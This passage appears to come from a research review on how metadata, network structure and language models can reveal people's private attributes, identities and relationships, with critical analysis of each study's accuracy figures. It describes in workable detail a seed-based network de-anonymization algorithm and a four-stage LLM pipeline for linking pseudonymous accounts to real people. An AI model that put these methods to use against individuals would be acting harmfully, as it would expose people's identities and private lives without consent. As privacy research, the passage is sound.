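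The researchers found it trivial to re-identify the people behind the numbers, and a program could infer locations and relationships, according to their summary as reproduced in beSpacific's *Study identifies metadata mining of telephone data by NSA*. The records also exposed very private matters, including a relapse of multiple sclerosis, a heart condition, an attempt to buy an automatic rifle and an abortion (MindBlog, 2016). Such things can be inferred without knowing what was said, because many of the numbers people call belong to clinics, shops and advice lines, and anyone can look them up.

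Phone records also cover people nobody suspects. An investigator can start from one number and collect every number it was in contact with (one "hop"), then every number those were in contact with, and so on. If each phone had 100 contacts with no overlap, two hops would reach about 10,000 phones and three hops about a million. The US government cut its limit from three hops to two to reduce these totals. Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window could reduce them further.

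The study is stronger evidence that metadata can reveal a relationship than it is for any particular success rate. In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) quotes, the researchers describe their data as small and unrepresentative and their machine learning as "relatively rudimentary". They also wanted better ground truth than Facebook. *Turnover in close friendships* lists several kinds of contact that mobile phone data leave out, including face-to-face meetings, social media and landline calls. Two people who share a house or an office may be close but rarely call each other.

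### Hidden lists and missing names

Hiding a friend list may not conceal the ties on it, because they can still appear on other people's lists. If Nadia hides her list of friends and Tom leaves his open, anyone who looks at Tom's profile can see that he knows her. *Revealing Privacy in Online Social Networks* (Holland and Guan) describes this weakness on many social networks, where an observer can recover a hidden list by visiting the profiles of the target's friends. *Finding “hidden” connections on LinkedIn* (Staddon, 2009) presents a simple way to discover a user's contacts on that site despite a privacy setting that LinkedIn's instructions suggested would conceal them.

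The owner of a network can instead remove everyone's name before sharing it with advertisers or researchers. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, showed that an attacker can restore many of the names by comparing the nameless network with another that covers some of the same people. The attacker starts with seeds, which are a few people whose accounts are already matched across the two networks. For each unmatched account in one network, a program then scores candidates in the other by their ties to the same matched people. Each such tie adds 1 ÷ √(the candidate's number of contacts) to the candidate's score.

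Suppose a nameless account has ties to three people already matched across the two networks. In the other network, Kim and Lou both have ties to the same three, but Kim has 9 contacts and Lou has 900. The program divides the number of shared ties by the square root of each candidate's number of contacts, so Kim scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1 and Lou scores 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1. It accepts Kim only if the best score is well above the second best and the same search in reverse, starting from Kim, picks the nameless account. Each new match then helps to find others. In one trial, on two overlapping samples of a single network, the process stopped after a few dozen correct matches if there were too few seeds (initial matches). With enough seeds, somewhere between 15 and 45, it spread through the network.

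For their main test, Narayanan and Shmatikov treated 224,000 Twitter accounts as nameless and tried to identify them from 3.3 million Flickr accounts, starting with 150 accounts already matched between the sites. They checked the results against about 27,000 people whose names or usernames matched on both sites, and gave more weight to people with more ties. Although less than 15% of these people's ties appeared on both sites, the program identified 30.8% of the people correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left the rest unidentified.

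The paper reports a 12% error rate, but that is a share of all the accounts in the check. About 28% of the identifications the program made were wrong. Identifying a tie requires getting both people right, and if the errors were independent, only about 52% of the ties between identified accounts would have two correct names. In 41% of the errors, though, the program picked someone with a direct tie to the right person, and a human investigator might well have corrected the mistake.

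Researchers later extended the approach to other kinds of records. *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) mentions attacks that use a social network to identify people in location data. Language models have since made it possible to link accounts by what their owners write.

### People who hide their ties

Everyone in these studies was behaving more or less normally. Conspirators avoid leaving traces, which makes their ties much harder to infer. Krebs (2002), a consultant who normally mapped business networks, faced this difficulty in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, which used newspaper reports to map the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001, and their associates. Krebs met three problems that the criminologist Malcolm Sparrow had described in 1991: investigators never find all the people and ties, it is hard to decide whom to include, and the network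 keeps changing.

Krebs read the news every day and added people and ties by hand. He gave the strongest ties to pairs who had lived or trained together, and the weakest to pairs with a single recorded transaction or an occasional meeting. His first map of the 19 hijackers was surprisingly sparse, with ties between only 27 of the 171 possible pairs and an average path of 4.75 steps from one hijacker to another. Some men on the same plane were more than two steps apart. Adding six ties from documented meetings, including one in Las Vegas, cut the average path to 2.79 steps. An observer who had missed those meetings would have had a very different picture of how the group coordinated.

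The hijackers' strongest ties came from school, family and training camps, and the men seldom used them while in the United States. This contradicts the assumption behind most of the methods above, that people who are close have frequent contact. Krebs wrote that strong ties in a covert network "may appear to be weak ties".

Missing ties would distort the picture less if they were missing at random. Suppose a leader has 12 ties and a courier has 6. If half of all ties leave no trace, at random, the observer will see about 6 for the leader and 3 for the courier, and the leader will still appear better connected. But if the leader hides 10 ties and the courier hides none, the observer will see 2 and 6, and the courier will look like the leader. Investigation adds another bias, because the police and the press find most ties around the people they are already looking at. The Enron email archive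 has a similar bias, because people whose mailboxes it includes appear to have more contacts.

Krebs published two versions of the wider map, and they show how much the answer can depend on what has come to light. The first covers 37 people. The second, in *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks*, covers about 60. The table gives three men's scores for betweenness centrality, the measure that picks out go-betweens:

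| | Map of 37 people | Map of about 60 people |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed Atta | 0.318 (second) | 0.588 (first) |
| Nawaf Alhazmi | 0.334 (first) | 0.154 (fourth) |
| Zacarias Moussaoui | 0.000 (joint last) | 0.232 (third) |

The person ranked second on the larger map was not on the smaller one. Krebs wrote that the smaller map's centrality scores did not necessarily confirm Atta as the leader, but that the larger map's scores supported that conclusion. By then, everyone following the news believed Atta was the leader, and Osama bin Laden had said so on a videotape. Without that independent evidence, an analyst with the smaller map could reasonably have picked Alhazmi as the main go-between and dismissed Moussaoui.

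Krebs also started with 19 names, which was a great advantage. Investigators found the connections quickly once they knew whom to look at. Before the attack, they would have had to pick the group out from millions of innocent people with similar travel and call patterns. Krebs therefore judged network analysis more useful for prosecuting crimes than for preventing them, and warned against guilt by association.

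### Adding what people wrote

Language models could use the content of messages, which these methods do not. A few sentences are often enough to tell a husband from a brother, which dispersion cannot do, or a confidant from a landlord, which phone records cannot do. Content matters most for people who are rarely in touch, because one revealing message may be better evidence of trust than many routine calls.

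The second is the ability to gather evidence from many unstructured sources. To find trust ties in a covert group, Krebs recommended looking for earlier contact through family, neighbourhood, school, military service or clubs. The evidence would be in public and court records, which might exist only in the suspect's home country. Link prediction cannot use such records until somebody has read them and turned them into a network, which Krebs spent weeks doing by hand. A language model can read far more documents, in many languages, and note the passage that supports each tie.

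Reading more sources does not necessarily provide more evidence. Krebs searched Google for the hijackers' names, but rarely found anything that the main newspapers had not reported, and distrusted the exceptions. Several widely reported stories about a cell in Detroit proved false within a week. A model that found the same false story on fifty websites could easily treat it as fifty pieces of evidence for a tie. A model would also find the most material about the people the press had covered most, so the bias towards visible people would remain.

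## Language models and private facts about individuals, 2023 to 2026

Attribute inference means working out an undisclosed fact about a person, such as age, home town or politics, from what they wrote. Specialised programs could already guess an author's age or sex, but only after training on texts by people whose age or sex was known. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether general-purpose language models could infer many kinds of fact without such training.

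Their threat model (a description of who is trying to learn what, and how) starts with an observer who has a collection of people's texts, perhaps from a public forum or leaked chats. The observer puts each person's texts into the same prompt and asks the model for its guesses and reasons. In one example, somebody complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre.

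### Eight facts from Reddit comments

For the main test, Staab and colleagues took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in discussion groups where people were likely to mention personal details. They read the comments themselves and recorded whatever they could infer about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. This took about 112 hours. They also rated how certain they were of each label, and scored the models only on the 1,066 labels they rated at least "quite certain".

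GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Smaller models did worse, with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% and the 70-billion-parameter version 66%.

The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost 1/100 as much as human investigators and took 1/240 of the time. These figures compare one person labelling every profile with one person running a script that processes many profiles at once. The time difference on a single profile was smaller, since GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds and a person took a few minutes.

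The 85.5% accuracy figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with what a careful reader had inferred about the Reddit users, because nobody asked the users for the true answers. A second researcher labelled about a quarter of the data, and the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were sure of. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222.

The answer key also left out any facts the readers could not work out. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of them. GPT-4 therefore recovered most of what a reader could find in the comments, but those facts may be a small part of what the users had kept private.

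A smaller experiment tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter authors from a 2018 competition whose organisers had independently recorded each author's sex. GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 90.2% of them. The competition's best specialised system had scored 82.2%, though on different authors.

The Reddit comments were old enough that the models might have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination. To check for this, Staab and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and compared the continuations with the originals. The close matches were mostly web addresses and well-known jokes. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorized the comments word for word, although they could still have learned something about the users from them.

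GPT-4 could still infer many personal details from the comments after a commercial tool had blanked out names, places, dates, ages and similar information. The tool could delete the name of a city, for example, but not local slang. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the labels that human readers had found easiest, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest.

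### Invented people

Staab and colleagues did not publish the Reddit profiles, because that would have exposed the users. Instead, they released 525 synthetic examples written by language models and checked by people. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on these, ranging from 94.7% on the easiest to 64.7% on the hardest. Later researchers also used invented people, partly to protect privacy and partly because the correct answers are known when the person is invented.

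*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to pictures. Its benchmark, PRISM, has more than 500 invented social media users. A language model first creates a profile for each user, with 12 attributes drawn from population statistics so that, for instance, income fits occupation. The attributes include most of those in the Reddit test, along with others such as health, religion, hobbies and shopping habits. Other models then write the user's posts and generate matching images.

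Six models tried to recover the profiles: Gemini, GPT-4o, Qwen, Grok, GLM and Doubao. Two models graded their answers from 0 to 100. One of the graders was GPT-4o and the other was a version of Qwen, so both came from families that were also taking the test. Gemini had the best score on seven attributes. The table sets its results beside GPT-4's on the Reddit profiles for the seven attributes that both tests cover:

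| Attribute | GPT-4, Reddit profiles | Gemini, invented profiles with images |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 27.3 |
| Location | 86.2 | 56.4 |
| Age | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| Education | 67.8 | 7.2 |
| Income | 62.5 | 1.2 |

The two tests used different models, texts and scoring rules, so the exact gaps mean little. But much of the fall in the lower rows probably comes from a difference in the answer keys. The key for Reddit users included a person's income only if a reader could infer it, while the key for invented users included an income for everyone, even when no post hinted at it.

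Li and colleagues report that adding images to text raised the models' average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9 and for physical appearance from 4.4 to 28.5, but lowered it for hobbies from 70.2 to 61.6. The gain for sex is hard to take at face value, because random guessing would score about 50. The text-only score of 18.5 suggests that the models often gave no usable answer.

The researchers also compared four of the six models with 20 computer science students, who were free to use search engines and language models. The students averaged 37.1 on a sample of the profiles, and the four models averaged between 47.5 and 54.3. The students needed about eight hours, whereas the fastest model needed less than one. However, the students beat all four models on education and on relationship status, which is the closest of the 12 attributes to a social tie. Models may have an advantage on posts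 that other models wrote, because those posts may contain the kinds of clue that a model would associate with the profile.

### Real people who gave their own answers

The best data for checking a model's guesses about people comes from the people themselves. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson recruited 262 people to try a new social network for at least five minutes. All the other users were programs. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the study's purpose and offered each participant a report in which GPT-4o guessed their personal attributes from their profile, posts, comments, likes and follows. They produced 218 reports and compared the guesses with the details participants had given the recruitment service.

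GPT-4o guessed gender correctly 78% of the time and age 43% of the time, much less often than GPT-4 did on the Reddit profiles (97.8% and 78.3%). Participants left only a few minutes of activity, while a Reddit profile could span years. This test also counted people who had revealed nothing about themselves, whom the Reddit answer key left out. Some participants said they had deliberately put false information in their profiles. Others stated the region where they lived, so guessing region did not always require inference.

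Low scores can also come from refusals. In the 2023 test, Google's models declined 10.7% of the requests, Anthropic's 2.8%, and Meta's and OpenAI's none. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as a defence. Its method rewrites the most revealing words in a text, then adds an ending that makes a model more likely to decline. On open models, the method cut correct inferences from around 50% to below 5%. The paper tests it partly on the 525 synthetic examples and on SynthPAI, another set of invented profiles. A model that refuses may still be able to make the inference, so a test of capability has to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

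### Politics from many weak clues

A few hundred comments on different subjects may reveal a lot about their author's politics, even if one comment about football reveals little. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested this with two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 Debate.org users who had described themselves as Republicans or Democrats. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users, whom the researchers labelled Republican or Democratic because other members had consistently approved of their comments in a conservative or a Democratic group.

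The researchers set aside texts on political topics and asked GPT-4o to guess each author's party from the rest, one text at a time, with a confidence score from 1 to 5. On Reddit, a "text" was everything a user had written in one discussion group. For each user, they then kept only the texts with the highest confidence and took a majority vote. They scored the guesses by the average of the F1 scores for the two parties, on which random guessing gets about 0.5:

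| | One non-political text | All of a user's non-political texts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 |

Combining texts improves accuracy. If each text pointed to the right party 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 11 texts would be right about 75% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since the model may misjudge many texts by a Democrat who hunts and drives a pickup truck. Selecting texts by confidence worked because GPT-4o scored above 0.8 on those where it reported the most confidence and little better than chance where it reported the least.

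On Debate.org, arguments about religion scored 0.742, almost as high as arguments about politics (0.750), while sport, music, fashion and films were much less informative. The results held when the researchers used stricter filters to remove political content from other topics. On single texts, though, GPT-4o was only slightly better than the best conventional classifier. With political texts included, it scored 0.647 against 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.624 against 0.579 on Reddit.

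The Debate.org labels are the stronger ground truth because users chose their own. The Reddit labels seem reasonable, since the majority vote of five human annotators matched them 92% of the time. But Lee and colleagues selected Reddit users who were active and popular among fellow partisans, which may be one reason the Reddit score is higher, since people with mild or mixed views would probably be harder to classify.

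### What an assistant gives away

An AI assistant that answers a person's email also leaves traces about that person. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recipient of an assistant's email could learn something the user had not chosen to share. For example, if an assistant booking a work trip for somebody with diabetes requests a low-sugar hotel breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, the travel coordinator can guess the condition even though the email never names it.

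InferPriv contains 950 invented cases that combine 10 users, 10 sensitive attributes and 10 routine tasks, leaving out implausible pairs such as a pregnant man. The attributes concern health, religion and money. In each case, the assistant's memory contains the user's background and ordinary activities, plus three records that point to one sensitive attribute. The assistant receives a routine message, such as a question about a hotel or a company dinner, and writes a reply. A second model then reads the reply and makes up to three guesses about the user.

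The ground truth is whatever the researchers put into the memory. They ran every case again without the three sensitive records and subtracted the rate at which the second model named the attribute anyway. This control matters because a model that often guessed "diabetes" would sometimes be right by luck. They scored only cases in which the assistant could complete the task without acting on the sensitive records.

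The table shows the results when the assistants had instructions not to overshare. The last column includes the replies that named the attribute outright.

| Assistant | Reply named the attribute | Second model could infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

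Without that instruction, the figures in the last column ranged from 19.4% to 61.3%. With it, more reasoning did not stop GPT-6.1-Sol from leaking the attribute, which it did in 29.4% of cases at low effort, 25.2% at medium and 28.6% at high.

The rates for a single email would be lower, because Huang and colleagues generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. The gap between the two columns also depends on their narrow definition of direct disclosure, which covers only the attribute's name or a close synonym. A request for a certified kosher meal or a mention of carrying insulin on board therefore counted as an indirect clue, though most readers would say it reveals the attribute. Even so, a filter that checks only for forbidden words would miss many of these leaks.

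### Linking accounts to people

Deanonymization is linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person, or to another account of the same person. The attacks that matched people by the structure of their networks needed network data, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can deanonymize accounts from ordinary posts.

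Researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed details that directly identified the person, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%, and gave no name in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

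The agent found fewer people on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 users of academic groups, at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the career posts were harder because many discussed software jobs without mentioning an employer or a project.

The researchers also tried the agent on people whose identities they did not know. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. The researchers picked 33 who had talked about their past research, and the agent proposed names for 11 of them. After checking by hand, the researchers judged nine of the names correct, but nobody confirmed this.

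### Four stages

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study because a success may be due to the model or the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that compares two fixed collections of accounts in four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the first stage, a language model reads each person's posts and summarizes the details that could help identify that person, such as jobs, places, interests and habits. The search stage turns each summary into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a computer can quickly find the most similar candidates among tens of thousands.

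In the third stage, a language model compares the person with the candidates on this shortlist and chooses the most likely match, or none. In some experiments, a stronger model then checks the choice. The last stage gives each match a confidence score, and the system reports only matches above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer matches, but they are more reliable.

The main test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The classical method in this comparison is an adaptation of another attack by Narayanan and Shmatikov, which linked anonymous film ratings from Netflix to public reviews. It describes each person by a set of attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones. The table shows recall, the share of the 987 people that each method found, at two levels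 of precision:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system found about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. The reasoning stage accounts for most of the gain, since search alone found about a tenth as many. The classical method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its result was only 0.1% because its scores could not separate these matches from the wrong ones.

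The task became harder only gradually as the pool of accounts grew. At 90% precision, the full system found 68.3% of people in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55.2% in the full pool of 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extended the trend to estimate about 45% for a pool of a million, a size nobody has tested.

### Two ways to know the right answer

Researchers cannot check a system's guesses about people who have successfully hidden their identities, because the correct answers are unknown. Lermen and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. In one, they took Hacker News users who had publicly linked their accounts to accounts on another website, removed the link and other direct identifiers, and tested whether the system could match the accounts again. This test uses real accounts and has a known answer, but the researchers warn that people who link their accounts may care little about anonymity,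 and that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

The other way was to split one person's Reddit history in two and treat the parts as separate accounts. This works for people who never revealed their names. In one experiment, the researchers separated each user's comments in the largest film discussion group from their comments in five smaller ones. The full system found only 2.8% of the 9,781 users at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%. Success depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

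Another experiment split each user's comments into two halves by date and discarded the year of comments between them. At 99% precision, the system found about a third of 5,000 users in a pool of 10,000. However, both halves came from the same account, and someone with a secret second account may deliberately write about other things there.

Lermen and colleagues concede that their recall figure may be too high for ordinary users, but argue that a name from their system would still be reliable because it should make no more wrong guesses about these users. This doesn't quite follow, because precision also falls when the system makes fewer correct guesses. If it names 450 of 1,000 people correctly and 5 wrongly, its precision is 99%. If the next 1,000 are more careful and it names only 50 correctly and 5 wrongly, its precision is 91%.

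Precision also falls when many of the people have no account in the pool, as is likely in practice. The researchers give a formula for this:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the share of people who have an account in the pool. Of those people, the system matches a share T correctly and a share M wrongly. F is the share of people without an account in the pool for whom the system names one anyway. With the invented figures T = 45%, M = 0.5% and F = 0.5%, precision is 99% if everyone has an account in the pool, 90% if one person in ten does, and 47% if one in a hundred does.

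An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. The researchers calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, their system could still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. But at that rarity, 90% precision allows only about one false identification per million people without a match. The test included just 5,000 such people, too few to measure an error rate that low, so the 9% figure is a guess. The results for pools where everyone has a match are much more reliable.

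Contamination is also possible. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They point out that the system did better when the models reasoned more, which memory alone would not explain.

### From people to ties

All these tests score facts about one person or links between one person's accounts, not ties between two people. Relationship status comes closest, but knowing that someone is married does not identify the spouse. A model could do very well on every test and still fail to work out who reports to whom.

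Facts about individuals narrow the search for ties between them. In the example of a firm with 200 staff, 1% of employee pairs were a manager and a direct subordinate. Learning that two people both work there raises the chance of a reporting line between them from almost nothing to 1%. Their job titles and departments could raise it further. But two people can share an employer, a city and a political party without having met, so attributes alone are even weaker evidence of trust than of a reporting line.

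Linking accounts is more directly useful because it identifies the nodes of a network. Without linking, someone who uses a real name on a professional site and a pseudonym on a forum would appear as two people, each with only some of that person's contacts.

As with network matching, the success rate is lower for ties than for people. If a system finds 45.1% of people, and the chances are independent, it will find both people in about 20% of ties. That share could be somewhat higher, because friends and colleagues may reveal similar amounts about themselves online. At 99% precision, both names would be right in about 98% of the ties where the system names two people.

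Ties can also help to identify people. When Lermen and colleagues edited the profiles, they removed web addresses and usernames but kept the names of colleagues, because searching for a colleague's name finds the colleague rather than the profile's owner. A colleague's name can still reveal where the owner works. In their example, the name of the AI researcher Yann LeCun points to Meta. An observer who knows some of a person's associates is therefore more likely to identify that person, and may then discover more associates. Network matching spreads in the same way. The experiments compared whole stages of the system, so they do not show how much the colleagues' names contributed.

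Little privacy research covers any of this. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the type of privacy risk they addressed. Only 5.8% dealt with inferring personal attributes indirectly, and 0.2%, or about three papers, with gathering scattered public information about someone. The rest were about leaks of training data (48.4%), exposure of users' chats through the companies that hold them (43.6%), and leaks from the material an AI system is working with (2.0%).

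The sorting matched a human reader's for 96% of a sample of 50 papers. This supports the overall pattern, but a sample of that size would usually contain only about three papers on attribute inference and none on gathering public information, so the smallest figures are rough. Mireshghallah and Li also note that much of the work on attribute inference before 2024 addressed an older problem, how to stop people from recovering personal details from embeddings. None of their five categories specifically covers inferring relationships between people.

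## Language models building networks from large document collections

Outside privacy research, people already use language models to extract ties from news, laboratory notebooks and released archives. This task, called relation extraction, involves finding pairs of entities in a text and labelling the relationship the text states or implies. Krebs did this by hand when he mapped the hijackers' network from newspapers. A language model can do it for hundreds of thousands of articles, but a single misread name can distort the network well beyond the entities mentioned in that sentence.

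### From documents to a graph

Take three invented newspaper reports. One says that Elena Novak, finance director of Harbour Bank, met Peter Lund on Monday. Another says that Novak criticised Lund over a merger. The last mentions that P. Lund advised Ms Novak for six years. A program can turn these into a network in five steps:

1. Find the names. The program marks every mention of a person or organisation, including "Elena Novak", "Novak" and "Ms Novak".
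2. Merge the variants. It decides that the seven mentions refer to two people and one bank.
3. Extract the relations. Novak works for the bank, met Lund and criticised him, and Lund advised Novak. All of these except the meeting have a direction.
4. Attach the evidence. The program stores the sentence, source and date with each relation, so that a person can check it.
5. Assemble the graph. Organisations become nodes as well as people. The designer must choose whether to keep the three relations between Novak and Lund apart or combine them into one tie.

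*Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline* (Solovev and Lasser, 2026) describes a system of this kind for Austrian and Polish news. A small model marks the names in each article, and a search program looks up possible matches in Wikidata, a public database of people, organisations and other things. A language model then reads the whole article and picks the match the article supports, or none. It also extracts relations of 102 fixed types, such as "spouse", "employer" and "criticizes", and marks each one as cooperative, hostile or neutral.

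Each step can go wrong in its own way:

| Step | Error | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Find names | The program misses a nickname | Some of that person's ties disappear |
| Merge variants | It treats one person's names as several people | A well-connected person becomes several minor ones |
| Merge variants | It treats two people with the same name as one | A false go-between joins two unrelated groups |
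| Extract relations | It reverses the direction | An adviser becomes the person who gets the advice |
| Extract relations | It picks the wrong type | A critic becomes an ally |
| Attach evidence | It counts copies of one document separately | A tie looks stronger than it is |
| Assemble the graph | It treats all relations alike | Rivals look like close associates |

Wrongly merging two people into one does the most widespread damage. Suppose a banker and a football coach are both called Peter Lund, and each knows ten people. If the program merges them, the network shows one man with 20 contacts. He also appears to connect 100 pairs of bankers and footballers who have no link, which gives him a very high betweenness score. The opposite error, splitting one person into several, is common in languages that change the endings of names. In Polish, "Tusk", "Donald Tusk" and "Tuska" can all refer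 to the same politician, and without merging he would become three nodes.

Solovev and Lasser encountered several of these errors and corrected many of them by hand. For a group of 29 Austrian politicians, they merged 68 stray name variants into the right people. The model sometimes misread sentences like "X criticised Y's party" and recorded X as a member of that party. The researchers also looked for communities among Polish politicians with an algorithm that ignored whether a relation was friendly or hostile. It grouped the leaders of the two main rival parties together because they criticise each other so often.

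Errors also compound from step to step. Suppose a program finds 95% of mentions, assigns 90% of those to the right person and extracts 70% of the relations. Because each tie involves two people, the program will connect the right people for only about half of the real ties, if the errors are independent.

### Hidden graphs and stated friendships

Researchers can measure these errors most easily when they know every tie. *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?* (Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of fictional reports written to train intelligence analysts, *Sign of the Crescent* and *Atlantic Storm*. Each person has a short description that does not list their connections, so a model has to infer them from shared activities or affiliations. Two annotators checked by hand who was connected to whom.

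The researchers mixed descriptions of connected people with descriptions of unconnected ones and asked models to recover the hidden graph. In the simplest version, the connected people came in separate pairs (edges). In the others, they formed stars, where one person is connected to several others, or cliques, where everyone is connected to everyone else.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely invented a connection but missed many, even in short texts. Its recall fell further as the texts grew longer, and its performance dropped sharply beyond about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), though its precision stayed high. Google's Gemini 2 found more of the connections, but its precision was less reliable. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not help, and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, did worse than GPT-4o on the longer texts.

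GPT-4o had its highest recall on cliques, and its performance on them declined more slowly as the texts grew longer. Yousuf and colleagues think the slower decline is probably due to the overlapping clues that the members' many connections provide. An isolated pair lacks these clues, which is a drawback when looking for hidden ties, because two people who conceal a relationship may have few visible contacts in common.

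The researchers' main score, memory drift, runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst):

drift = 1 − max(0, (2 × TP − 0.5 × FP − FN) ÷ 2P).

Here TP is the number of ties the model gets right, FP the number it invents, FN the number it misses, and P the number of real ties. If a model finds two of four ties and invents none, its precision is 100% and its recall 50%, but its drift is 0.75. Missing a tie instead of finding it raises drift six times as much as inventing one. That weighting may suit an analyst who wants every lead. But on a map that names real people, a false tie could easily be the more serious mistake, and different weights would make cautious models score better.

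*SocialMaze* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a later part of the task, in which a model is given some relationships and must deduce the rest. Every pair of people has either a good or a bad relationship, and a friend's friend is always a friend. If Ana is friends with Ben, Ben is friends with Carla, and Carla and Dev are on bad terms, then Ana and Dev must be on bad terms. The model must answer questions about particular pairs, the members of a friend group, or the number of groups.

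Another task in the same benchmark uses unreliable statements. Players in a game accuse or clear one another of being the criminal. Some always tell the truth, some may lie, and others are wrong about their own role. The model has to identify the criminal and work out its own true role. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two tasks:

| | Deducing relationships from true statements | Deducing roles from unreliable statements |
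|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.6 | 65.4 |
| o1 | 99.2 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 73.6 |
| People | no score | 64.2 |

The relationship task was already too easy for the best models of 2025, so it can't measure later progress. Its rules also make it easier than real life, where friendship is not transitive. Almaatouq and colleagues found that only about half of the friendships students named were even mutual. The lower scores in the last column suggest that deciding whom to believe was harder for these models than following the logic.

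Newer models have surpassed those used in both benchmarks. The 2,000-token limit therefore describes models from 2024 and is a poor guide to how much text a current model can handle.

### Laboratory notebooks

Real documents are messier, and someone has to read a sample of them to create an answer key. *Large language models recover scientific collaboration networks from text* (Jeyaram, Ward and Santolini, 2024) uses the public online notebooks of teams in iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. The 106,207 pages, from 2,265 teams, describe who did what and which other teams helped.

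Their method makes two passes. In the first, a model lists every relationship it can find, even doubtful ones. In the second, it matches the names to an official list of teams and the descriptions to a fixed set of categories, and drops whatever does not fit. A single-pass version kept more of the context but gave worse results, at least with the cheaper model they tested.

GPT-4 found 91% of the ties between teams in 200 passages that the researchers had labelled by hand. A conventional program that looked for approximate matches to team names found 69%. The program had trouble when a notebook referred to a team by its university or by a member's first name, and it could confuse similar names such as UCL and UCLA.

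The kind of tie was much harder to identify. GPT-3.5 had to choose among joint work, advice, exchange of materials, a meetup and "other", and it picked the same category as the human reader only 26% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random choice. Accuracy was 65% for meetups but 16% for "work", probably because teams write "we worked with" about almost any contact. Jeyaram and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may partly explain the low accuracy. A network can therefore show fairly accurately who is connected to whom but be nearly useless for telling an adviser from a supplier.

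The researchers also tested whether the models could match the members of each team to their tasks. The newer GPT-4 Turbo models found 79% of the links between members and tasks, but only 62% of the links they proposed were right. GPT-4o showed the opposite tendency on the intelligence texts, where it was cautious about proposing links. The first pass was designed to collect doubtful relationships, so the balance between missed and false ties depends on the instructions as well as the model.

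### Political elites in the news

News articles describe a wider range of relationships than laboratory notebooks do, and they often report hostile ones. Solovev and Lasser tested their system on articles that trained annotators had read. A claim counted as correct if the article supported it, even if the model's label differed from the annotators'. Language models helped judge the matches.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
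|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction only, 74 German articles | 77.8% | 53.7% | 63.5% |
| Whole system, 100 Polish articles | 57.4% | 49.3% | 53.0% |

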